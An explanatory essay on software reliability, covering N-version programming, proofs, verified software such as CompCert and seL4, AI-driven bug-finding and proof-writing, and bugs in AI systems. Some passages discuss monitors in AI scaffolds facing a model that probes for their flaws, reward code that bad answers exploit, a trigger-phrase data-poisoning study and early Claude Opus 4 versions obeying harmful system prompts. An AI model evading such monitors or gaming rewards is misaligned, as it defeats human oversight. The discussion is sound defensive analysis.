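If one program is not reliable enough, engineers could have separate teams write three versions and use the majority's output. The vote goes wrong only if at least two programs fail together. If each fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together in about three runs per million. Researchers proposed this method, called N-version programming, in 1978. AI has recently made it cheaper to write many versions of a program, and people have begun experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

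The estimated failure rate depends heavily on whether the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli took three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the calculation shows only that the chance is between zero and about one in 100.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in 1986. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they asked 27 students at two universities to work separately from the same specification. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random tests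 and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 700 per million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 would be expected if they had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student checked whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

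Based on the published counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed on about 37 tests in a million. A single version failed about 19 times as often. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one test in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 30.

Students wrote the programs in the experiment, which were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other problems. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. Other researchers' experiments have also found that versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

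Even if the teams don't copy one another, their programs can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of the hard ones and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often, because one program's failure is a sign that the input was hard. The same inputs could easily be hard for versions written by one AI model, or by several models with similar training.

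Testing can't establish that versions fail independently, either. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Using different designs can still be worthwhile. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that Airbus flight controls have used different designs on a massive scale, apparently without a critical failure where the designs were diverse. But that record came after the aircraft entered service, and regulators need an estimate beforehand.

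### From proof to probability

A proof seems to be the wrong kind of evidence for a failure rate, because a program either meets its specification or doesn't. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, suggested a way to connect them. An assessor can estimate the probability that the software is perfect. Rushby gives the short derivation:

P(fails) = P(fails if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect)

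Perfect software never fails, so the term before the plus sign is zero. The probability that the software fails if it is imperfect may be unknown, but it is at most 1. The chance of failure therefore cannot exceed the chance that the software is imperfect.

The chance that a program is imperfect doesn't grow with use, but the expected number of failures does. Suppose testers have shown that a program fails less than once in 10,000 hours on average. Over ten million flight hours, a fleet could still be expected to have up to 1,000 failures. If an assessor instead has good grounds for a 1% chance that the program is imperfect, the chance that the fleet ever has a failure is at most 1%. But if the program is imperfect, the assessor has no limit on how often it fails, and it might fail every day.

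A particular program is either perfect or not, so Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same job with the same methods. The 1% is the fraction of those programs that would be imperfect. In practice, the figure is a measure of how strongly an assessor doubts that the program is perfect after looking at the evidence, which can include a proof, reviews, tests and the simplicity of the code.

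This also suggests an answer to Rushby's question about why a few extra objectives should make aviation software a hundred times less likely to fail. He and Littlewood regard the objectives as evidence that the software is perfect, and the extra checks raise the probability that it is. They also cite a result by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo that a growing record of service without a failure should do more to persuade an assessor that the software is perfect than that it has a tiny failure rate.

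### A complex system with a simple monitor

Littlewood's idea is most useful for a pair of systems, one complex and one simple. It grew out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The plant's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the system was perfect, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor, so the reactor is in danger only if both systems fail.

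Suppose a complex system fails once in 10,000 demands, and an assessor puts the chance that its simple monitor is imperfect at one in 1,000. The combined chance of failure on a demand is then at most 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million. Showing this by testing the pair would take 30 million demands without a failure. Testing the complex system alone takes 30,000, and the proof and other evidence about the monitor support the rest of the claim.

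Multiplying probabilities was a mistake for the student programs, so it needs a justification here. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, that an imperfect monitor misses every failure of the complex system. The pair therefore fails only if the complex system fails on this demand and the monitor is imperfect. Whether the monitor is imperfect is the same for easy and hard demands, so knowing this doesn't help predict whether the complex system will fail on this one. Once the two probabilities are known, the events are independent, which statisticians call conditional independence. Two fallible programs lack this property, because a failure of one suggests a hard input on which the other may also fail.

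Multiplying the two probabilities works only once they are known. Assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs can be linked. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers misunderstood the plant. If they did, the complex system fails once in 100 demands and the monitor has a one-in-ten chance of being imperfect. Otherwise both are flawless. The average figures are still one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, which multiply to one in 10 million. But the pair's chance of failure is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 100,000, which is a hundred times higher.

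Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a separate term for causes that defeat both systems, such as a shared sensor or a shared misunderstanding. British nuclear guidance advises against claiming a failure probability below one in 100,000 for such causes. Adding that figure to the one in ten million gives a total of about one in 100,000, almost all of it from the shared causes, so a better proof of the monitor would hardly change the total.

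Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, continued the work on assessors whose beliefs are linked. They showed that assessors can multiply the claimed failure probabilities and add the doubts. Someone who is 95% sure of the one in 10,000 figure and 90% sure of the one in 1,000 figure can be at least 85% sure of one in ten million, whatever the link between the two beliefs. The result is rigorous but leaves up to a 15% chance that the true figure is worse, with no limit on how much worse.

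An AI developer could treat the model as the complex system and a small, proved piece of the scaffold as the monitor. If the developer doesn't trust the tests of the model, an assessor can assume that the model tries to break its limits on every task. The combined limit is then the monitor's one in 1,000. That is far weaker than one in ten million, but it holds for the monitor's whole life and doesn't depend on the model behaving in use as it did in tests. "Perfect" must then mean that the monitor withstands a model that looks for its flaws, which is harder to believe than that the monitor copes with accidents. If the monitor is another neural network, nobody can credibly claim that it is perfect, so the developer again has two fallible programs and can't multiply their failure rates.

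A monitor can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't. In May 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled, and its instrument displays went blank for a while as the pilots struggled to recover. A monitor had treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as faulty data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby say the monitor did what its designers had required, and that the requirement itself was wrong. They estimate that a one-in-1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect may be acceptable where the danger is that it misses a failure, but that the chance might need to be one in a million where a false alarm is itself dangerous.

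Designers trying to avoid false alarms can also block useful warnings. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer controlling the fuel could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate computer was monitoring the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning system blocked its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have given a much earlier warning with few false alarms.

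### How an assessor weighs a proof

A proof doesn't directly give the one in 1,000 figure. An assessor has to estimate it by considering each way the proof could be misleading. Rushby suggests rough figures for a carefully verified monitor.

| What could be wrong | What engineers can do about it | Rushby's suggested chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirements:** the monitor guards against the wrong thing | Analyse the hazards of the whole system | None, because he leaves this to the system's safety case |
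| **Formalisation:** the formal statement differs from what people meant | Try to prove things that should follow from it, and look for counterexamples to things that shouldn't | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Gaps:** the proof leaves out part of the program or its machine | Test the finished program on the real machine | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Tools:** the prover accepts a false proof | Use a small kernel, or several independent checkers | 1 in 100,000 or less |

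Adding the three figures gives about one in 5,000. The checks against formalisation errors matter because people are poor judges of formal statements they have only read. Researchers used software to analyse a set of specifications that had never been checked by machine, including some from industry, and found flaws in most of them. Others have found flaws in Rushby's own specifications, though none that made his theorems false. A contradictory specification is especially dangerous because anything can be proved from a contradiction. Engineers can rule out contradictions by constructing an example that satisfies every assumption.

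Rushby leaves the risk of wrong requirements out of his estimate because they would undermine the whole system, not only its monitor. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but someone still has to add the risk back. A 1% chance that the requirements are wrong would be about 50 times as large as all the risk in his estimate.

Proofs that no machine has checked need a larger allowance for error. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, by Gwern, collects anecdotes about mistakes in published mathematics. Ralph Boas, a mathematician who edited a journal of reviews, reportedly said that most new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition and could fix every error without major changes to the theorems, except in one late paper. Gwern concludes that published results are usually right,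 although their proofs are often wrong.

That pattern is less reassuring for programmers. Mathematicians choose what to prove partly by a well-trained sense of what is true. But a claim that a program is correct for every input is false if a single input breaks it, and the programmer may have no intuition about that input, as with Bentley's binary search. An assessor who has only a handwritten proof of a program should therefore not assume that, if the proof is wrong, the program is probably still right.

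Track records could in principle replace some of this judgement. According to a standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed *n* times out of *n* should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes, the chance that the next attempt fails is one in 22. To reach one in 1,000 from the record alone, the assessor would need 998 successes in a row on similar programs, and some way of knowing that each program was perfect.

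Nobody has collected such records. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that formal methods had improved but that people were not recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. In his June 2025 slides, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini still described expensive analyses that support claims of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong". Littlewood and Rushby consider anything from one in 100 to one in 10,000 a credible chance of imperfection for a verified monitor. If that monitor is paired with a complex system that fails once in 10,000 demands, the combined chance of failure is between one in a million and one in 100 million, not counting causes that could defeat both.

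## How has proved software fared beside unproved software?

Nobody keeps a full record of how proved programs turn out, but researchers have tested a few of them very hard, and people have decades of experience with unproved ones. In 1996 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare asked how software had become so reliable without proof. He had published a set of logical rules for proving programs correct in 1969, and for years afterwards it seemed reasonable to expect that large programs would be too unreliable to use unless programmers adopted something similar. Few did, yet large programs mostly worked. Hoare cited a survey by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie of several thousand deaths linked to computers. Software errors explained only ten or so, and most of those victims were cancer patients who had received wrong doses of radiation.

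Hoare's answer was that programmers had come to work much as other engineers do. They reviewed designs carefully, tested with inputs chosen to expose likely mistakes, and kept fixing errors in products already in use. They also over-engineered, for instance by adding checks that catch a wrong value before it can do damage. Hoare thought proof had played only a small direct part in this, but that research on it had given programmers a better understanding of their work.

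Fixing errors after release makes sense for a word processor, whose users can survive its early failures. The approach also depends on the remaining bugs rarely causing errors. Some caused trouble so rarely that leaving them alone was often wiser than risking a fix, as long as nobody went looking for them.

### How many bugs are there?

Steve McConnell's programming handbook Code Complete gives an industry average of 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered code. It also reports that testers at Microsoft's applications division in the early 1990s found 10 to 20 defects per thousand lines before release, and that the released product had about 0.5.

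The space shuttle's software did far better. The journalist Charles Fishman reported in 1996 that its last three versions, each 420,000 lines long, had one known error each, while a commercial program of similar complexity would have had about 5,000. The 260 people who maintained it relied on reviews, testing and a detailed history of every past mistake. The group spent $35 million a year, or about $83 per line.

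All these figures count only the bugs that somebody noticed. A program can have a low bug density because it has few bugs or because few people looked for them. The figures also ignore severity, so a misspelt menu counts as much as a bug that delivers the wrong dose of radiation.

Britain's Defence Standard 00-55, which used to require proof, led to a rare direct comparison of proof and testing. Suppliers had to both prove and test the system that helps ships operate helicopters, and Steve King and colleagues counted the faults that each activity found. Proofs about the specification took 2.5% of the project's effort and found 16% of the faults. Testing the separate pieces of code found about the same share but took 25% of the effort. The proofs therefore found about ten times as many faults for the same effort, although they came earlier, when there were more faults to find. Tests of the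 whole system still found more than a fifth of the faults.

In 1997, Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton examined an air traffic information system whose developers had used formal methods to design some parts. After delivery, the whole system had fewer than one fault per thousand lines, a low rate, but they found no convincing evidence that formal design alone had made those parts better than the rest. Formal design is weaker than a machine-checked proof of the code, so the result is only indirect evidence about proved software.

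### Software that met its specification and failed

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, including a routine that stored a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed in 16 bits, which can hold a number no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large to fit.

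The specification required a guidance computer that met an error like this to report it and shut down, and it did, although the routine that failed had no use after lift-off. The backup computer, running the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main flight computer then treated the error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

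The engineers had examined seven conversions of this kind and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save processing time, reasoning that those values could not grow too large. That was true for Ariane 4, but the official inquiry found that the guidance system's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory.

A proof based on Ariane 4's trajectory would have been sound but would not have saved Ariane 5. I think a proof would still have added something to the tests, because a proof tool can't show that the number fits until somebody states a maximum speed. A reviewer could then have compared that maximum with the new rocket's flight plan.

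In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, too, the software behaved as its makers had specified. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis described a system that could move the aircraft's tail surface by 0.6 degrees, while the version in service could move it by 2.5 degrees. The analysis also did not account for the system starting again each time the pilots corrected it.

Other methods had already made coding errors rare in aviation software, so proving the code could prevent few more. Most software is developed with far less care, and tests of proved programs give a better idea than aviation does of what proof can do for it.

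### What testers found in proved software

A bug in a compiler can turn a correct program into a faulty one. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described three years of testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran each version and compared the answers. If one answer differed from the others, its compiler was probably wrong. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

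This method works only if different compilers don't make the same mistake. Programs written by Knight and Leveson's students had often failed on the same inputs, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer. One likely reason is that each test program ended by printing a checksum, a number calculated from all its results, so two compilers would have had to go wrong in exactly the same way to agree.

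One of the compilers was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France had developed together with a proof that the translated program behaves as the original should. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) calls it one of the first major successes in verifying software on a large scale. Csmith found faults in CompCert, but they were outside the proof. Several were in the first stage, which reads the C program and had not yet been proved. Others arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction.

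A compiler's middle stages rearrange a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs in these stages in every compiler they tested except CompCert, whose middle stages had been proved correct. By early 2011 they had used about six years of processor time to test the version of CompCert then in development, and had found no mistranslations.

CompCert rearranges programs less aggressively than its rivals, so it has fewer places where such bugs can occur. That probably explains some of the difference but not all of it, since the tests found mistranslations in every unproved compiler. In Leroy's measurements from 2009, the programs CompCert translated ran about 12% slower than those translated by GCC, a widely used compiler, at a common setting. Proved software isn't always slower, though. Slides from Lean describe SampCert, a proved library that adds random noise to data to protect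 people's privacy. Amazon uses it in a commercial service, and for one kind of noise it runs more than twice as fast as an unproved alternative.

The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and testing and light use had turned up 16 defects. Proving that the C code matched its detailed design exposed another 144, or about 17 per thousand lines, which is within McConnell's range for ordinary software. None of the 144 came from a flawed algorithm, because an earlier stage of the proof had already led the team to correct the design.

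The kernel took about 2.2 person-years to design and write, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The team estimated that it could build and prove a similar kernel in about eight person-years in total, roughly twice the effort expected for an ordinary one.

Between 2012 and 2017, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA put seL4 into an unmanned helicopter made by Boeing. Professional attackers started with control of the part that ran the camera software. They could crash that part but couldn't reach the flight controls from it. At the start of the programme, attackers had easily taken over a small drone that ran conventional software. This is encouraging, but a few weeks of attacks by one team can't establish much about how the system would fare against a determined enemy with years to attack it. seL4's release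 notes also list fixes for faults, including some in versions that run on several processor cores, which the proof did not cover.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington studied three verified distributed systems, which are programs that keep several computers in agreement even when some crash or messages go missing. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the protocols, the rules the computers follow to reach agreement. Protocols are notoriously easy to get wrong, and the proofs covered them.

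Eleven of the bugs were in unproved code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing tool that focused on the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A proof can thus make testing more effective, because testers know which small part of the program to concentrate on.

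### Hidden bugs are easier to find

Hoare's explanation depended partly on rare bugs staying rare, and AI has made that less likely. *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries* (The Hacker News, February 2026) reported an early example of Anthropic's models finding flaws. One of the flaws could have survived tests that ran every line and took every branch, because only a very specific sequence of operations triggered it.

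The numbers soon grew much larger. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its strongest models for finding security flaws, found 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. AI companies' own systems have flaws too. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

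Anthropic (2026) also publishes a running count of the flaws that its models find in open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| **Candidate flaws that the models found** | 37,966 |
| **Candidates that outside security firms reviewed** | 6,376 |
| **Reviewed candidates that the firms confirmed** | 6,009 |
| **Flaws reported to the software's maintainers** | 5,087 |
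| **Reported flaws known to have a fix** | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the other candidates, because the company gives priority to the most serious ones. Some of the confirmed flaws were duplicates or too minor for maintainers to fix, and more than half of the reports went to maintainers without an outside review. Even so, the models are finding real bugs faster than people can deal with them. Maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the reported flaws, although some fixes were probably still on the way.

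If maintainers keep up, AI could make unproved software much better, because it speeds up the error removal that Hoare described. But it is hard to know when enough bugs have been removed. Suppose a program has 100 serious bugs and its owners use a model that finds 90 of them. An attacker with a different model has a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining ten. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of finding at least one. A proof that covers the relevant property would rule out all ten.

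This argument applies to software that attackers can reach. The binary search flaw is still harmless on a clinic's list of 10,000 patients, because attackers will not find a list of a billion entries there, however long they search.

### AI-written proofs

Proof used to take too much work for most software, as the 20 person-years spent on seL4 suggest. AI first helped with individual steps. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a stage when the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex steps by itself but still needed an expert as its "project manager".

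Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, later used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that handle digital money. This checker rejects programs that could misuse data in memory. According to the slides from Lean, the 39,000-line proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired proofs after changes, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

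A much larger project followed in October 2026, when Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as evidence that verification no longer requires years of expert effort. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a theorem about every input up to a certain size, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

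EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. For each one, the program finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. The work took a few weeks.

RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, about 900 times as many as the original seL4 proof had. The line count overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while Claude's proofs show mainly that programs don't crash. The attempt also exposed hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with almost 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes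 of memory. Claude repaired the bugs it found and proved the repaired versions, so the guarantees don't cover the old versions that people may still be running.

The guarantees have other limits too:

- **Input size.** A bug that needs more than 64 megabytes of input could remain, and the image decoder's bug came close to that limit.
- **Machine.** The proofs cover programs for RISC-V processors that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Most phones and laptops use other processors, and many programs do several things at once.
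- **Entry points.** Other ways into the same library may still lead to a crash.
- **Property.** An image decoder that always returns the wrong picture would satisfy the theorem.

Unlike many others, these proofs cover the instructions that the processor executes, so nobody has to trust a compiler. Anthropic also invited outsiders to check the work and is publishing specifications for programs it could not prove, which is useful because a list of successes alone would mislead readers about how often the method works.

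Encryption is another natural target, because experts have already described in detail what it should do. Besides Google DeepMind's proof of Signal's encryption code, a public project called Signal Shot aims to use Lean to verify the messaging service's protocol and the code that implements it. Signal is working on it with Lean's developers and the Beneficial AI Foundation, which involves Max Tegmark. The project needs better tools as well as better AI. Lean's developers found that proofs about long programs slowed down disproportionately with length, so they built a new framework, without which verifying anything as large as Signal would be too slow.

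AI-written proofs are weak in the same places as older ones. The Lean version of zlib came with a proof that decompression restores the original file, but its makers did not verify the code that opens ZIP archives, and a small malformed archive could crash it. Proof checkers can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug, since fixed, that let a nonsensical proof pass.

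### Why the specification becomes the bottleneck

The project with 123 libraries could avoid most of the work of writing specifications because "it never crashes" is a reasonable requirement for almost any program, and the existing tests already determined which code to run. But most of what people want from a program is specific to it. Banking software, for example, must pay the right person.

A logic bug breaks a rule of this kind, often without causing a crash that an automated tool could notice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using AI to find such bugs. The researchers took 21 known bugs from four widely used libraries, including the database SQLite, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. In one version of the experiment, the model had to work out what rule the code should obey, and in the other, the researchers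 told it the rule. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Code review:** the model reads the code and tests its suspicions | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| **Informal proof:** the model tries to argue that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
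| **Symbolic execution:** a tool works out which inputs lead to each outcome | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21, though the tool itself confirmed only 2 |
| **Fuzzing:** a tool tries many generated inputs | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The model found a violation easily when given the rule, but had much more difficulty working out the rule from the code. The experiment probably exaggerates this difference, because the researchers supplied the one rule that the code broke, which strongly hinted at where to look. A full specification would also contain many rules that the code obeys.

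Newer models are better at the harder version. With code review alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, because the recent models could recall, without seeing the code, most of the bugs that were public by the end of 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one, and Mythos 5.2 found five, so the improvement seems real, though the sample is small.

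Nine of the 21 bugs came from SQLite, whose developers say their tests achieve MC/DC, the coverage that aviation requires at level A. The experiment also found 316 other bugs in old versions of the four libraries, 127 of them new to the maintainers. In separate work, informal proofs exposed more than 100 bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier, which decides whether a small program is safe to run inside the operating system's core. Despite its name, the verifier is ordinary unproved code. A scaffold that confines an AI model may rely on similar checkers.

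If models can infer rules, they might also write the specifications. But a model could infer a rule from faulty code and treat the fault as intended. A model that reads only the bank's first withdrawal function might conclude that money should go to the previous customer's account, although it would more likely notice something odd. Subtler mistakes look more like deliberate choices. Only someone who knows what the bank wants can tell the difference, and sometimes the bank has never decided what it wants.

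People who have used AI for proofs describe this shift. Rahul Dalal, a mathematician at the cryptography company Succinct, had Claude formalise the main theorems from thirty pages of new arguments that nobody had yet reviewed. Dalal writes in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that most of the human labour went into checking that the formal statements matched the paper's meaning. He still did not regard the result as a substitute for peer review.

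Sometimes there is no exact specification to check a program against. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes the investment firm's attempt to build a proved compiler for Solidity, a language for financial programs on the Ethereum network. The firm proved the second half of the translation but had not built the first, partly because Solidity had no formal definition of what its programs mean. Without that definition, there was no exact standard for a correct translation, so the firm had to start writing one itself.

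Writing a specification can be worthwhile even before any code exists. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how a blockchain company, with only a written proposal, began trying to prove that its design would always leave users enough money to pay their fees. Within weeks, the attempt exposed an error in the proposal. The company's first proof covered a simplified model of the design, and it later proved that the real C++ function behaves the same way.

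That second proof is often missing. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, lets a user check that a particular AI model produced a particular reply. Its design exists as a paper, a formal version in Lean and the code that runs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team doesn't promise that all three agree, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

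Several startups now want to use AI to verify ordinary software. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first define how each program should behave. Even then, designers can't anticipate everything users will do with it. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* adds that formal code can be sloppy too, which matters more when an AI writes thousands of definitions that few people read. If one model writes the program, the specification and the proof, it can carry the same misunderstanding into all three.

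## Which bugs can an AI system tolerate?

Proofs cover very little of the software that AI companies run today. The rest contains bugs, and so do the data and the scoring programs that companies use to train their models, yet the models mostly work. Some of these bugs are as harmless as the faulty search on a clinic's short list, but others can change a model's goals.

How much harm a bug does depends mostly on whether anybody notices it, whether people can undo its effects, and whether optimisation steers the system towards it. Optimisation means any process that seeks a higher score, either by adjusting the weights in training or by trying many answers and keeping the best. The table separates the software that serves the model to users from the rest of the scaffold, because bugs in the serving software tend to behave differently.

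| Where the bug is | Who usually notices | How people undo it | Does optimisation steer towards it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Numerical code** | Often nobody, because the errors look like chance | Correct the code, and retrain if the bug was there in training | Rarely |
| **Training data** | Testers, if they happen to test the right behaviour | More training, which may only partly work | No, but an attacker can plant bad data |
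| **Reward or grading code** | Anyone who reads the answers, unless the answers look right | Correct the score and retrain | Yes, if some bad answers score well |
| **Serving software** | Users | Go back to an earlier version | No |
| **Rest of the scaffold** | Users, or outsiders whose computers the model reaches | Correct the code, though harm to outsiders may be permanent | Yes, if the bug loosens a limit on the model |

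### Bugs that engineers can take back

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three serving bugs that made its Claude models worse for some users in August and September 2025. On 5 August, a routing error began sending ordinary requests to servers set aside for very long documents. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change in how the company spread work between servers then raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour. Users whose requests went to the wrong server tended to stay on it, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed none.

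A wrong setting caused the second bug, which occasionally made a model put Thai or Chinese characters into an answer to an English question, or make an obvious syntax error in code.

The third bug was in the arithmetic. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word (or piece of a word), discards the least likely ones and picks at random from the rest. Two parts of Anthropic's program rounded the probabilities differently, so they could disagree about which word was most likely, and the program sometimes discarded that word. Engineers found this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a bug in a compiler. The compiler's fast method of finding the likeliest words sometimes returned completely wrong results, and this could even depend on whether debugging tools were switched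 on. The engineers replaced it with an exact method.

Anthropic's tests missed the bugs, and user complaints led to the investigation. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. This made the bugs less harmful but also harder to find, because a few wrong words hardly changed its test scores.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had similar trouble in 2026, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The agent normally keeps its earlier reasoning to refer back to. In March, engineers tried to save money by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every step, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and use by the company's own staff. Engineers took more than a week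 to find the cause. They later gave two models the faulty change and the surrounding code, and the newer model found the bug.

In April the company added an instruction telling the model to write no more than 25 words between actions. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the release, scores fell by 3% on one test in a broader set, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. No proof about the program could have caught this mistake, because the program passed on the instruction correctly.

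None of these faults changed the weights, so engineers recovered the old behaviour by restoring or correcting the software. That makes such bugs tolerable for a chatbot whose users can put up with a few weeks of worse answers. A hospital that used the same model to suggest doses would be much less able to tolerate a wrong word, and would have more reason to pay for a compiler that has been proved correct.

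### What training absorbs and what it hides

A bug during training affects the weights, so correcting the code afterwards is not enough to fix the model. Neural networks do tolerate some errors surprisingly well, though. In 2017 David Rolnick and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits using data that included each picture once with the correct label and 100 times with random labels. The networks still got more than 90% of the test digits right.

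Simple counting explains most of this. Among 100 random labels for a picture of a seven, each of the ten digits appears about ten times. The correct label adds one more, so seven leads by about 11 to 10. Chance can easily reverse that lead for a single picture, but over thousands of pictures the random labels even out and the correct label stays ahead. The networks do need a larger set of correct examples, however.

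Errors that all push a model in the same direction do not cancel out. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted 250 documents in the training data of language models to make them write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. It worked at every size they tried, up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, the planted documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. A developer can therefore learn very little about the damage from the share of bad data alone.

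When an AI system compensates for a bug, the bug can be harder to notice. In 2019, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the example of a program that mirrors some of its training pictures but not the labels that mark where things are. The network can learn to recognise mirrored pictures and mirror its own answers, so it works fairly well and the developer sees only a somewhat disappointing score.

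Developers of much larger models make mistakes of this kind too. Anthropic found two while testing early versions of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Those versions would carry out clearly harmful requests if the system prompt, the opening text that gives a model its role, told them to. Anthropic discovered it had left out the only set of training examples about harmful system prompts. It thought this was only part of the cause, and it needed several kinds of further training to correct the behaviour.

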